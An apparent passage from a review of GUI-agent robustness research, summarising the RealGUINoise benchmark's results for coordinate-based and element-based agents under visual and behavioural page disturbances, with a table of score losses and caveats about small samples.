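Both methods concern single clicks, whereas *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested complete agents on 172 web and 35 mobile tasks, with and without 42 kinds of disturbance. Some disturbances are visual, such as small fonts, cookie banners and autoplaying videos. Others delay the page, change how it responds or add misleading text. Each agent had three attempts at a task, each of up to ten steps, and passed if any attempt succeeded. Six of the seven agents used GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Claude Computer Use, used Claude Opus 4.8.

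The three agents that choose coordinates (Claude Computer Use, Self-Operating Computer and Mobile-Agent-E) lost relatively little performance under visual disturbances. Several agents that choose elements, including Browser-Use and AppAgent, lost more. Access to page code or a list of elements did not consistently help. Wu and colleagues call these patterns "exploratory rather than causal" because the agents also differ in how they plan, remember and carry out actions.

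The results for four of the agents, over all kinds of disturbance, show how much depends on the measure:

| Agent | Names targets by | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Loss in points | Loss relative to undisturbed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer (web) | Coordinates | 85.6% | 71.4% | 14.2 | 16.6% |
| WebVoyager (web) | Elements | 31.3% | 17.9% | 13.4 | 42.9% |
| Mobile-Agent-E (mobile) | Coordinates | 40.0% | 25.7% | 14.3 | 35.8% |
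| AppAgent (mobile) | Elements | 40.0% | 8.6% | 31.4 | 78.6% |

Self-Operating Computer and WebVoyager lost almost the same number of points, but WebVoyager looks much less robust in the last column because it solved so few tasks at the start. The two mobile agents are easier to compare because they started with the same score and used the same model. However, they were tested on only 35 tasks. Their scores correspond to a fall from 14 solved tasks to nine for Mobile-Agent-E and to three for AppAgent, a difference of six tasks.

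These results seem to conflict with *TimeWarp*, where Qwen's scores varied less between page designs when it read page code. The conflict may be due to the kind of change to the page. A new font or color scheme can alter every pixel of a screenshot without changing the list of elements. An embedded advertisement adds entries to that list, and a transparent frame can intercept a click on the correct element.
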